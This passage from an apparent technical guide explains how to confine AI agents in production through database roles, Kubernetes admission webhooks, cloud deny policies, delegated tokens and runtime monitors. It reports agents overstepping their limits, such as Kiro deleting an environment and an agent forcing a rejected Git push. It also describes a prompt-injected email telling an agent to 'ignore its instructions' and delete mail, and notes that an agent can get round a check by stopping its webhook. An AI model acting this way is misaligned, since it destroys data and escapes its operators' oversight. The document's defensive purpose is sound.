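Live data still seems exposed in three ways. The published application has its own connection to production, so if the agent writes code that deletes customer records, that code will delete real ones after publication. Users can also connect an application to an outside database, where Replit's restriction may not apply. And if a user renames a column without confirming the rename during publication, Replit drops the column's data. Copying an older application also copied its database address, so the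 original and the copy used the same data. Replit did not shut down those shared databases until 8 June 2026.

Publishing also copies constraints and row-level security policies to production, but not functions, procedures, triggers or grants. If the payment team had built `issue_refund` in a Replit development database, publishing would not copy it or the grant that lets the agent run it. Somebody has to install such protections in production separately and confirm that they are there.

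A database can enforce a freeze if the agent has its own role. The team revokes that role's permission to write, and the server refuses the agent's next update. PostgreSQL can also make a role's transactions read-only by default, but any session can switch that setting off.

Nobody has explained why the queries came back empty, but row-level security can produce the same result. Crunchy Data's *Row Security Policies* explains that the server doesn't process rows that fail the policy's test. A table full of customers can therefore look empty to a role without permission to see them, and an attempt to update one of them usually reports zero rows changed instead of an error. An agent might conclude that the data is missing and try to recreate it. For operations that the agent should never attempt, withholding the grant is better than filtering rows because the database refuses explicitly.

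### How a Kubernetes cluster decides on a request

A cluster is a group of machines that run programs together. Kubernetes manages a cluster through its API server, which handles every request to create, change or delete something and stores the result in a database called etcd. Suppose an agent asks the API server to delete `ledger`, the claim that reserves disk space for the payment records.

The API server first authenticates the request by using a token or certificate to identify the account that sent it. It then authorizes the request, usually by looking for a role that allows this account to delete claims in this part of the cluster. A role can let the agent delete every claim there, or only claims listed by name. It can't select claims by label or contents, so it can't limit the agent to whichever claims are labelled as temporary. Kyverno's *Kubernetes Admission Controllers* recommends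 admission control for such finer distinctions.

Admission control runs after authorization and before the API server stores anything. Some of its checks are built in, and others are webhooks, which are outside programs that the API server calls with the details of the request. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes mutating webhooks, which run first and can alter a request, and validating webhooks, which then accept or reject the result. This order prevents a later alteration from invalidating a check that has already passed.

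The team labels the claims it wants to keep and registers a validating webhook. The relevant part of its configuration is:

```yaml
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  apiVersions: ["v1"]
  resources: ["persistentvolumeclaims"]
  operations: ["UPDATE", "DELETE"]
failurePolicy: Fail
timeoutSeconds: 5
```

The webhook rejects requests to delete a labelled claim or remove its label. Otherwise, the agent could remove the label and then delete the claim. The rule shouldn't exempt Kubernetes' own accounts, because when the agent deletes a whole namespace (the area of the cluster that contains the claim), a Kubernetes program deletes the contents.

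If the webhook is down or takes longer than five seconds, the result depends on `failurePolicy`. According to caas-team's *webhookController.mutatingWebhookConfiguration*, the API server lets the request proceed if the policy is `Ignore` and rejects it if the policy is `Fail`.

With `Ignore`, the check doesn't run while the webhook is down, so an agent that can stop the webhook's program can disable the check without changing the rule. Some projects choose `Ignore` anyway. According to its *Admission Webhooks* documentation, KEDA 2.13, a tool that adjusts how many copies of a program run, registers its webhooks with `Ignore` by default, and users who want validation every time must change the setting.

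`Fail` is the right choice for protecting data, but it can cause outages. *KEP-5793*, a Kubernetes design proposal, mentions webhooks that can lock a cluster out of its own authentication by intercepting the requests it uses to check identities. The risk depends on how much the rule covers. If the webhook above fails, people can't change or delete disk claims until it recovers, but everything else in the cluster keeps working.

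When the decision depends only on the request and the stored object, the team does not need an outside program. Kubernetes can evaluate a policy written as a short expression inside the API server, so there is no webhook that could fail. An administrator, or an agent with the administrator's credentials, can still delete the policy through the API.

Kubernetes 1.36 introduced a way to close that gap (Kubernetes, 2026). The API server loads some policies from files on its own disk, which nobody can change through the API. The published example blocks any change to a policy or webhook configuration that has a protective label. It checks for the label on the stored version of the object, so removing the label in the same request doesn't bypass the rule.

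Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* lists the feature as alpha and off by default. KEP-5793 leaves out synchronization between API servers, so every API server in a cluster needs its own copy of the file. A request sent to a server without the file would presumably pass. Customers who rent a managed cluster usually can't put files on the API server.

Admission control covers only requests to the API server. An agent allowed to open a shell inside a running container can connect from there to a database and delete rows. An admission rule can block the agent from opening the shell, but the API server doesn't inspect the SQL commands the agent runs in it.

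### Deny policies and deletion protection in cloud accounts

A company usually has several accounts with its cloud provider and groups them into an organization. The administrators of each account decide who may do what there, so an agent with an administrator's credentials can grant itself any permission in the account. An organization-wide deny policy sets a limit from outside. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls it a service control policy. If *A* is the set of actions that an account's own rules allow and *D* is the set that the organization denies, the permitted actions are

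*A* ∖ *D*.

An account administrator can add to *A* but can't remove anything from *D*. On AWS, this limit applies even to the account's root user, but not to the organization's management account, so production databases and agents don't belong in that account.

A deny policy suits actions that nobody should need in normal work, such as deleting production databases, deleting backups or switching off the audit log. It is awkward in accounts where developers create and delete test databases every day. Keeping production in a separate account lets the organization apply the policy there without restricting the development account.

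Deletion protection is a setting on a single resource that makes the provider refuse every request to delete it. It works well against a mistaken command, but anyone allowed to change the setting can turn it off and try again. An agent may do this within seconds of reading the error message, much as Karakun's agent forced a push that Git had rejected. Permission to change the setting should therefore stay with people or programs outside the agent's reach.

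Grigorev added deletion protection in both Terraform and his AWS permissions, and he stopped letting the agent run Terraform commands. The Terraform protection is a line in the configuration file that makes Terraform reject any plan to destroy the resource. It doesn't block direct API calls, and it disappears if someone removes the resource's whole entry from the file. The AWS protection applies to both Terraform and direct API calls.

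### Making a change reversible

Grants, admission rules and deny policies prevent a change, while delayed deletion and backups let a team undo one. A team needs both because preventive rules can't catch every harmful command, and a reversible deletion can still take a service offline, as Grigorev's did for about a day.

With delayed deletion, the provider hides a resource at once but keeps its data for a fixed period. Replit disables access to a removed production database and deletes it permanently after seven days, and Railway now waits 48 hours before it deletes a volume. The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion before the period ends. Seven days is plenty if the deletion stops a shop from taking orders, but may not be enough for an archive that people open once a month. The delay must also apply to every interface, and the actor who requested the deletion shouldn't be able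 to shorten it.

Delaying the removal of a database doesn't protect against changes inside it. Replit treats recovering a removed database and restoring deleted rows as separate procedures. Restoring rows requires backups, and their usefulness depends on how often a team makes them and how long it keeps them. With nightly backups, a team can lose up to a day's data. If it keeps them for 14 days but notices a slow corruption 20 days after it began, all the remaining backups are corrupted.

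No credential that can delete the original data should be able to delete its backups. Grigorev lost his snapshots along with his database because one command could delete both. It is safer to have a second account collect the copies itself, so that production has no credential for that account. Some storage services can also lock a copy for a set period, during which even the account owner can't delete it. Grigorev now regularly tests whether he can restore his database.

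The two kinds of rule match up as follows for some of the changes in this section:

| Change | What can prevent it | What can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting refund totals | Procedure without direct update permission | Backup of the rows |
| Dropping a table | Ownership by a role the agent can't use | Backup of the database |
| Deleting a disk claim in a cluster | Admission rule | A setting that keeps the disk after the claim is gone |
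| Deleting a whole cloud database | Deletion protection, organization-wide deny policy | Delayed deletion, copies in another account |
| Paying a refund to a customer | Limit in the procedure | Nothing the team controls |
| Sending customer data outside the company | Refusing read access, blocking the connection | Nothing |

The team can't rely on recovery for the actions in the last two rows. Restoring the database after a wrong refund would erase the record of the payment while the customer kept the money. The preventive rule for these actions has to be strict, even if it sometimes blocks legitimate work. Where recovery is quick and complete, the team can give the agent more freedom, for example by letting it delete anything in a development database that a script rebuilds every night.

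## Giving the agent its own identity and the least authority it needs

Database grants, deny policies and branch rulesets all apply to accounts. If the agent logs in as Ines, they treat it as Ines.

### What a server can tell about the caller

A server can identify the account behind a credential, but it cannot reliably determine whether a person or a program sent the request. Some programs label their requests by name, but any other program can send the same label. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes this limit in OAuth, a widely used standard that lets people give a program access to an account without sharing the password. The server cannot distinguish one action taken with an OAuth token from any other action that the token permits.

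For this reason, Karakun's developer could not block only the agent's pushes, and any bypass list that includes Ines also covers her agent. After a deletion, the logs show only that Ines's account made the request, so Omar has to ask her whether she or her agent made it. If he revokes the credential to stop the agent, Ines loses her access too.

Some systems can record both the user's identity and the agent's. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) mentions token exchange, an extension of OAuth that can represent either impersonation or delegation. The new token names only the user under impersonation, but under delegation it also names the program acting for the user. A server that reads both names can then apply a separate rule to the agent and log which agent made each request and for which user.

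### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, stopped working in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported a 13-hour interruption. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper also reported that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

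Amazon blames a misconfigured role and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorization by default. Amazon describes the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and says no customer contacted it about the interruption. The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving Amazon Q Developer, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment.

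The two accounts disagree more about blame than about access. If the engineer's role was too broad and Kiro used it, Kiro had permissions that nobody had chosen for it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have made the same mistake. But a separate role for Kiro, without permission to delete that environment, would have stopped the agent even if the engineer's role was too broad.

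Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. It didn't specify in its statement whether a reviewer approves each change or only the access. A reviewer who approves only the access may not see the commands the agent later runs.

### Setting up the agent's account

It is safer to build an agent's permissions up from nothing than to copy a developer's role and trim it:

1. Create a service account or application identity that only this agent uses, with separate ones for staging and production. Keep it out of groups whose permissions it would inherit.
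2. Let it read the data its work requires, and nothing else.
3. When a real task fails for lack of a permission, add that one operation and write down which task needed it.
4. Limit the operation to named resources in a named environment, such as restarting the `payments` service in staging.
5. Issue tokens that expire soon after the task.
6. Remove every stronger credential from the machines that the agent can read.

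Read-only access still carries risks. An agent might read a password in a configuration file and use it elsewhere, or copy customer records into a public message. The agent's account should therefore start with read access to only a few named sources.

A single role that covers every task often grants more access than any one task needs, as *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends deriving permissions from the task, so that an agent asked to fix a failing test doesn't get write access to the pipeline. If most of the agent's work falls into three or four kinds of task, the team can write a role for each by hand.

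Limits on resources matter even for programs that don't seem powerful. In 2025, malicious instructions got into the Amazon Q extension for VS Code, a code editor. AWS attributed this to "an inappropriately scoped GitHub token" in the project's build configuration, according to TechTarget.

A token that expires after 15 minutes is useless to someone who finds it in a log the next day. But a short lifetime doesn't prevent immediate misuse, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. A short lifetime also achieves little if the agent holds a permanent key for requesting new tokens. A separate service should issue each token after verifying which machine or job is requesting it.

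Many tool servers don't yet support this arrangement. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examined 7,973 live servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to offer tools to agents. It found that 40.55% required no authentication, 29% relied on static tokens or API keys, and 30.45% used OAuth, whose access tokens normally expire.

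The last step is hardest on a developer's own machine, where saved logins accumulate. It is simpler to run the agent in a container or on a separate machine that never had those logins than to find them all. Somebody should then log in as the agent's user and search the files and environment variables for credentials. They should also try the internal address where many cloud machines can fetch a token for the machine's own account.

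After tightening an agent's access, the team should rerun some ordinary tasks. *Permission Denied* tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict security policies and found that the effects on performance and cost varied by model.

### Letting a proxy hold the credential

An agent can also use a service without ever holding its credential. Suppose the agent needs to restart the payment service in staging:

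1. It sends the request, without the cloud credential, to a proxy on another machine.
2. The proxy identifies the agent and compares the operation and its arguments with what the agent may do.
3. If the request is allowed, the proxy adds the credential and forwards it to the cloud provider.
4. The proxy removes any secrets from the reply and returns the rest to the agent.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind for services such as Gmail and Slack. The agent submits a plan, the system works out the permissions the plan needs, and the user approves any that are new. The system then checks every call and attaches the user's real credentials only if the granted permissions cover that call. Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter design, SUDP, in which the user approves a standardized description of one operation. A custodian holds the credentials and carries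 out the operation that matches the approval, so the agent can't get approval for one request and send another.

A proxy stops the agent from copying the credential, but the agent can still misuse any operation the proxy allows. If the agent can choose the destination, it can make the proxy send the credential to an attacker's server, so the team must limit the proxy to fixed destinations. If the proxy allows requests that create new tokens, the reply may give the agent a new credential. The service should also accept the credential only from the proxy's address, in case the agent finds another copy.

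### The confused deputy

A program can hold its authority properly and still use it for the wrong person. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells what he calls a nearly true story about this from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers:

1. Tymshare installed a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX.
2. The compiler collected statistics in a file called STAT in the same directory. To make this possible, the staff gave it permission to write files in SYSX.
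3. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL.
4. Users could give the compiler the name of a file for optional debugging output. One user gave it the name of the billing file.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and allowed it, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

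Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write the statistics, and the user was supposed to provide the authority to write the debugging output. The compiler had no way to indicate to the operating system which authority it was using. Hardy explains that checking for the name BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed, and that banning the whole directory could have blocked legitimate requests. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two.

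An agent that reads messages from strangers is in a similar position. Zhu and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an agent to summarize a customer's support message and email the summary to her team. Suppose the agent's token also lets it delete mail:

1. The agent opens the message, which contains a line telling it to ignore its instructions and delete all emails.
2. The model receives Alice's request and the stranger's line as text in the same input.
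3. If the model follows the stranger's line, it calls the delete operation.
4. The mail server verifies Alice's token, finds that it permits deletion, and deletes her mail.

The stranger had no access to Alice's mailbox and needed none. The Tymshare user could choose only which file the compiler overwrote, whereas the stranger can try to choose the operation too. Giving the agent its own account doesn't solve this, and can create a second version of the problem if several people share the agent. A junior colleague could ask it to delete a database that only Ines may delete. The server should therefore permit only what both the agent and the person asking may do. If *A* is the set of actions the agent's account allows and *U* is the set the user may take, the limit is

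*A* ∩ *U*.

This limit doesn't help Alice if both she and her agent may delete mail. Agent software may not check the deletion either. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three control which tools the model can use, but they don't check whether each call, with its actual arguments, is authorized before running it.

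### What capabilities change

Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and authorizes its holder to use it. Under this design, Tymshare gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user supplies another for the debugging output. A user who can't write to the billing file has no such capability to give the compiler. Typing the file's name doesn't work either, because the compiler no longer opens files by name.

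Alice's agent could similarly receive one capability to read the support message and another to send a single email to her team. It would then have no way to delete anything, whatever the message said.

Someone still has to choose the agent's capabilities, preferably before the agent reads any untrusted text. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, a design for coding agents that predicts the authority a task will need before repository text or tool output is available. The surrounding program validates the prediction and turns it into a fixed limit on the task's authority. If the agent passes work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent can receive only authority within that limit.

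Other designs limit the agent's authority to a single operation. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, in *PAuth*, contrast permission to transfer money with permission to transfer $100 to Bob. In tests reported in *Beyond OAuth*, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a task's boundaries can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may request more than the user intended.

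Capabilities also can't make the agent use its remaining authority well. The compiler's code specifies which capability to use for which output, but a language model chooses each time, and a stranger's text can influence its choice. Even with only two capabilities, Alice's agent might send her team a false summary that the stranger dictated.

Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read customer records and post public comments can publish the records. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that reviewing permissions one by one misses such chains. Such reviews also miss an agent that can't read sensitive data itself but can approve access for someone else. *AgentCap* (2026) has rules that stop an agent from holding two permissions known to be hazardous together, but someone has to identify each pair in advance.

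### How often agents use more authority than they need

Even a model that nobody is attacking may choose more authority than its task requires. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any of which could complete the task. They made some calls to the low-privilege tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error, and counted how often a model used a high-privilege tool within five turns while a sufficient low-privilege one was still available.

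Six of the 11 models used high-privilege tools unnecessarily in more than 30% of cases. The worst, Qwen3-8B, did so in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Tool failures made this more common. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 cases, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The failures were unrelated to permissions, so higher privileges were not the remedy. Prompt instructions gave only limited protection after such failures, but additional training substantially reduced the unnecessary use.

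*OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied unnecessary access to private data in eight domains. All seven models it tested went beyond what the request authorized, and the specificity of the request was the best predictor of how far they exceeded it. The researchers' remedy, SelfAudit, cut the privacy-related excess by 43%.

Both studies used controlled tests, so their rates may differ from those in deployed systems. Newer models may also do better. Removing unneeded permissions works regardless of which model the agent runs.

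### Deriving the minimum automatically

Writing a narrow role for each task takes work, so several groups have tried to automate it. Zhu and colleagues calculate the minimum permissions using OAuth scopes, which are named bundles of operations. Their system treats a scope as more sensitive if it covers more operations, and searches for the least sensitive combination that covers the agent's plan. On synthetic requests for ten real applications, it added at most 7% to the running time. When language models chose the permissions instead, commercial models found the optimum in 70–83% of cases and open-source models in 20–34%. The method also showed that six real connectors, which link an assistant to a service, had more permissions than they needed.

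Counting operations is a rough measure of danger, since one permission to delete everything can be worse than twenty permissions to read. There may also be no single smallest set of permissions for a task. Suppose an agent needs the title of one file. One scope reveals the titles of all files, and another reveals the full contents of a few, including that one. Either scope is enough, but each reveals something the other doesn't. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) studies this problem in published scope tables. Google's table lists the scopes that authorize each operation. Any one of them is enough, and the developer chooses which to use.

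Language models seem to have difficulty deciding which permissions an agent needs. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, asked models to list the files that an agent would need to read, write or execute in 120 terminal tasks. Leading models often left out necessary permissions while including unused or sensitive ones, and more reasoning didn't fix this. Results improved when the model first simulated the task to list everything it might need, then reviewed each entry. This method reduced the success of attacks on every model tested.

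In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) trained a small language model to predict from a task's description which permissions it needs. The system grants a permission only if the department's role allows it, the model predicts that the task needs it, and no rule forbids the combination. The data set had 600 invented tasks at an invented company, with 15 possible permissions. Noyan trained the model on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100.

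The role limits alone removed 27.9% of permissions, weighted by risk, compared with granting all 15. Adding the trained model raised this to 84.4%. But the measure also counts permissions removed by mistake, and 21% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed a needed permission in only 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for the trained model. Noyan had decided beforehand that fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a needed permission, and neither model met that standard at any setting. An attacker who can alter the task description may also be able to make the system grant too many permissions.

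### Cutting an existing role with a month of logs

Most teams already have an agent with a role that has grown over time. *MCP-38* (2026) describes how tool servers request more permissions as they gain features, but never give any up when those features disappear. Logs can show which permissions an agent has used. If *G* is the set of permissions granted and *L* is the set that appears in the logs, the candidates for removal are

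*G* ∖ *L*.

Suppose the payment team's maintenance agent has ten permissions in the cloud account and used five of them in the last 30 days:

| Permission granted | Calls in 30 days | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs of every service | 412, all for `payments` | Limit to `payments` |
| Read configuration in every environment | 96, all in staging | Limit to staging |
| Deploy to staging | 38 | Keep |
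| Restart any service | 3, all for `payments` | Limit to `payments` |
| Delete files in any storage area | 2, both in the test area | Limit to the test area |
| Deploy to production | 0 | Remove, because the release pipeline does this |
| Delete a database | 0 | Remove |
| Change access policies | 0 | Remove |
| Restore a database from backup | 0 | Move to a role that a maintainer activates |
| Renew the website's certificate | 0 | Move to a scheduled job with its own account |

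The agent's everyday role shrinks from ten permissions to five, four of which now cover fewer resources. The team has to compare resources and environments as well as operations, because a list of operations alone would have left the agent able to delete files anywhere. The team also has to confirm that the logs cover every operation, since some cloud services don't log reads of individual files unless the customer turns that logging on.

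A month without a call is weak evidence that nobody needs a permission. If the need for an operation arises at random, on average once every *T* months, the probability that it doesn't arise in *t* months is

*e*^(−*t*/*T*).

An operation needed once a quarter would therefore be missing from 72% of one-month logs. One needed once a year would be missing from 92% of one-month logs and 37% of one-year logs. Collecting logs for longer helps, but someone still has to work out what event would require each unused permission. The backup instructions, the calendar of scheduled work and notes from past outages are good places to look.

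*Permissions on the Loose* (2026) deals with a similar problem in serverless applications, which are programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. It works out the minimum permissions from the requests a program makes, then restores the developer's other permissions that meet certain conditions. This recovers permissions that the program needs but the code analysis missed, and it can't add any that the developer hadn't granted.

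The payment team can put the restoration permission in a separate role that the agent can request but not activate. When a restoration is necessary, Ines or Omar activates the role for an hour, after which the token expires. Before removing the other permissions, the team can test the narrower role in staging by running the agent's usual tasks. After the change, someone should read the log of refused requests for a few weeks. A refusal might mean that the team overlooked a permission the agent needs, or that the agent tried something it shouldn't, so nobody should give back a permission just because the agent asked for it.

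Logs can also show more access than the agent needs, because it may have used a broad permission where a narrower one would have worked. The team can test this by removing one permission at a time and repeating the task. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates such a test for the instruction files that coding agents read. The system runs a task with all the permissions that a file requests, then repeats it from the same starting point with one permission removed. If both results pass the functional tests, the task didn't need that permission, and the system flags the file as suspicious. It flagged all 314 malicious files and 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of $0.22 per file.

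The payment team's agent may have made its two deletions in the test area as part of a cleanup that a nightly script already does. If the agent can still do its usual tasks in staging without permission to delete files, the team can remove that permission too.

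## Mediating the agent's actions with a monitor

Removing permissions doesn't help when an agent needs two permissions that are harmful in combination. The payment team's support agent, for example, may need to read customer records and post comments on a public issue tracker. A monitor is a program that checks each of the agent's calls before the call runs, taking earlier calls into account. It can allow both actions but refuse a public comment once the agent has read customer data. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) argues that ordinary policy engines are a poor fit for such rules because they decide each request independently.

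### The monitoring cycle

The monitor repeats the same steps for every call the agent proposes:

1. It intercepts the call and keeps it from running.
2. It works out the state that the call would produce.
3. It evaluates the policy on that state.
4. It releases the call and records the new state, or refuses the call and keeps the old one.
5. It returns the tool's result or the reason for the refusal, and the agent decides what to try next.

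Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, give a notation for this. Let *S* be the set of states and *T* the set of possible calls, each made up of a tool and its arguments. The transition function Δ: *S* × *T* → *S* gives the state that follows a call, and the policy Π: *S* → {Allow, Block} gives the verdict. When the agent proposes call *t*ₖ in state *s*ₖ, the monitor computes

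*s*′ = Δ(*s*ₖ, *t*ₖ).

If Π(*s*′) is Allow, the call runs and *s*ₖ₊₁ = *s*′. If it is Block, the call doesn't run and *s*ₖ₊₁ = *s*ₖ.

The state has to contain only what the policy needs. For the support agent, it can be a pair (*r*, *p*), where *r* becomes 1 when the agent reads customer data and *p* becomes 1 when it posts in public after doing so. The policy blocks any state in which *p* is 1. The agent makes three calls:

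| Call | State before | State it would produce | Verdict | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t*₁: read a customer's record | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | Allow | (1, 0) |
| *t*₂: add a note to an internal ticket | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Allow | (1, 0) |
| *t*₃: comment on the public tracker | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | Block | (1, 0) |

The monitor refuses *t*₃ because of *t*₁. If the agent had posted the same comment before reading the record, the state would have stayed at (0, 0) and the monitor would have allowed it. The policy ignores the text of the comment, so it also blocks a harmless comment such as "fixed in version 2.4".

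A monitor has to intercept an action before it takes effect. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) tested a rival monitor, AgentSentinel, which checks events after they happen and kills the process responsible. In 24 of 340 attacks, AgentSentinel killed the process after all the damage was done, and in another 37, after part of it was done.

The monitor's record also has to be current. If the agent sends *t*₁ and *t*₃ at the same time, a monitor might check both against (0, 0) and release both. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) avoids this by processing one call at a time. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that can handle several agents at once but delays each verdict until its record includes everything the call depends on.

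A call can also fail after the monitor releases it. If the agent is allowed to send one email and the mail server reports an error, the email may or may not have gone out. Agenra uses up the permission before the tool runs and doesn't restore it after a failure. This can block a legitimate retry, but it prevents the agent from sending the email twice.

The state may need to outlast a single conversation. Palumbo and colleagues tried FORGE on OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps separate conversations with different people but shares one memory across them. If the support agent saves a customer's details to such a memory, it could publish them in a new conversation whose state starts at (0, 0).

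### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which policies a monitor can enforce by following a program step by step and stopping it before a forbidden step. Because the monitor has a record of the program's past steps but can't predict its future ones, it can enforce only policies whose violation occurs at a definite step and can't be undone by later steps. Computer scientists call these policies safety properties. One example is "no public comment after reading customer data."

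Schneider described the enforcement as a security automaton, a state machine that tracks the program's steps and stops the program when it attempts a step the current state doesn't permit. The support agent's policy needs only two states, one before the agent reads customer data and one after. The monitors in this section refuse the forbidden call instead of stopping the agent, so the agent can continue with the rest of its task.

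A monitor of this kind can't enforce the rule that every customer who asks for a refund eventually gets an answer. However long the customer has waited, the agent might still answer at its next step, so no step counts as the violation. A two-day deadline would make the violation detectable, but a monitor that can only refuse calls still can't write the answer. Tallam proposes a wider set of responses, such as changing a call's arguments, referring it to a person or rolling back its effect, but has not tested the full design with live agents.

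A monitor can't determine information flow from a single run, because whether customer data influenced a comment depends on what the agent would have written if the data had been different. Monitors therefore enforce a stricter rule that they can check, such as blocking every public comment after the agent reads customer data, which also blocks harmless comments.

A monitor can also block legitimate work because it cannot predict the agent's later calls. Suppose the agent has two single-use permissions, one to delete either file A or file B and one to delete either A or C. When the agent deletes A, the monitor has to choose which permission to use up. Using the first prevents the agent from deleting B later, and using the second prevents it from deleting C. Shivakumar and colleagues, adapting an earlier result by Barth and Mitchell on digital licences, prove that no deterministic rule based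 only on past calls can allow both the task of deleting A then B and the task of deleting A then C.

Widening a permission can therefore break a working task. Suppose the policy lists two single-use permissions, the first to delete file B and the second to delete file A, and the monitor always uses the first permission that fits. The agent can delete A and then B. If the team extends the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up and the deletion of B fails. The agent can also now delete A twice, which the old policy prevented.

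Agenra includes a check that compares an old policy with a new one and certifies that every sequence of calls the old one allowed will still work. On 51 revisions that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote, it certified all 21 that preserved the existing tasks and none of the 30 that broke a task. A certified revision can still be unsafe. For example, raising a limit from one email to two preserves every existing task but allows the second email that the limit was meant to block.

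### Monitors that intercept tool calls

Most agent monitors sit where the agent's software passes a call to a tool. Progent, a system from 2025, controls privileges one call at a time. According to Palumbo and colleagues' comparison, it enforces its rules deterministically but doesn't track which earlier messages and results influenced a call. Progent therefore suits rules such as a list of addresses the agent may email, but not the support agent's policy.

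FORGE does track those influences. Its policies are in Datalog, a logic language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. The support agent's policy could look like this, where `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
CustomerData(e) :- ReadsCustomers(e).
CustomerData(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), CustomerData(d).
Deny(a) :- PostsInPublic(a), CustomerData(a).
```

The second rule applies repeatedly, so an event counts as containing customer data if any chain of dependencies leads back to a read. FORGE treats each model response as depending on every message in that model's history. Within one conversation, the result is the same as with the pair (*r*, *p*). But if two agents work side by side and only one has read customer data, the other can still post.

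The approach also worked for pushing code in a case study with Copilot Chat, a coding agent in VS Code. FORGE held back `git push` until a code analyser and a search for secrets had covered every recent edit. If the agent edited a file after the scan, the old scan no longer counted.

Palumbo and colleagues ran FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text hidden in tool results tries to redirect the agent from ordinary office tasks. They used GPT-4o, an older model, on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs, and repeated everything five times. All the agents in the table also had a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results:

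| Additional defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model selects the allowed tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, strict information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, policy on where each argument came from | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

FORGE's strict policy blocks consequential calls whenever untrusted text has entered the conversation. This cautious substitute for tracking true information flow can make an agent much less useful. The other FORGE policy checks whether the user requested the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. Compared with selecting the tools in advance, it stops about 21 more of the 949 attacks, but the agent completes about 11 fewer of the 97 ordinary tasks. For an agent that can only draft replies, selecting the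 tools in advance may be the better choice.

FORGE's own decisions took a median of less than a millisecond in a separate customer-service test. On AgentDojo, it raised the median running time by about 6% and the mean by 30%, from 5.93 to 7.70 seconds. Some runs evidently took much longer, and Palumbo and colleagues report that extra model calls after refusals add to the overhead.

Refusals can also help the agent complete its task correctly. In the customer-service test, agents had to follow long written rules on bookings and refunds, and FORGE enforced a Datalog version of the same rules. The average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail tasks. The effect differed by model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did slightly worse on both.

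Agenra's policy language adds limits on how often an agent may take an action and where individual arguments may come from. In the main example, an agent must send Alice one email containing the public parts of a private report. The policy requires that the email's text come from the program that selects public fields, that the address match the one returned by a designated directory, and that the agent make only one attempt. The monitor checks each argument separately, so unsanitized text fails the check even if the address is sanitized.

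Agenra runs its decision procedure in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and uses Lean to verify proofs about the procedure. Of these systems, Agenra probably comes closest to meeting Anderson's demand for a mechanism small enough to analyse completely. But the proofs don't cover the Python code that translates the policy and calls the tools, and they depend on each tool doing only what its declaration lists.

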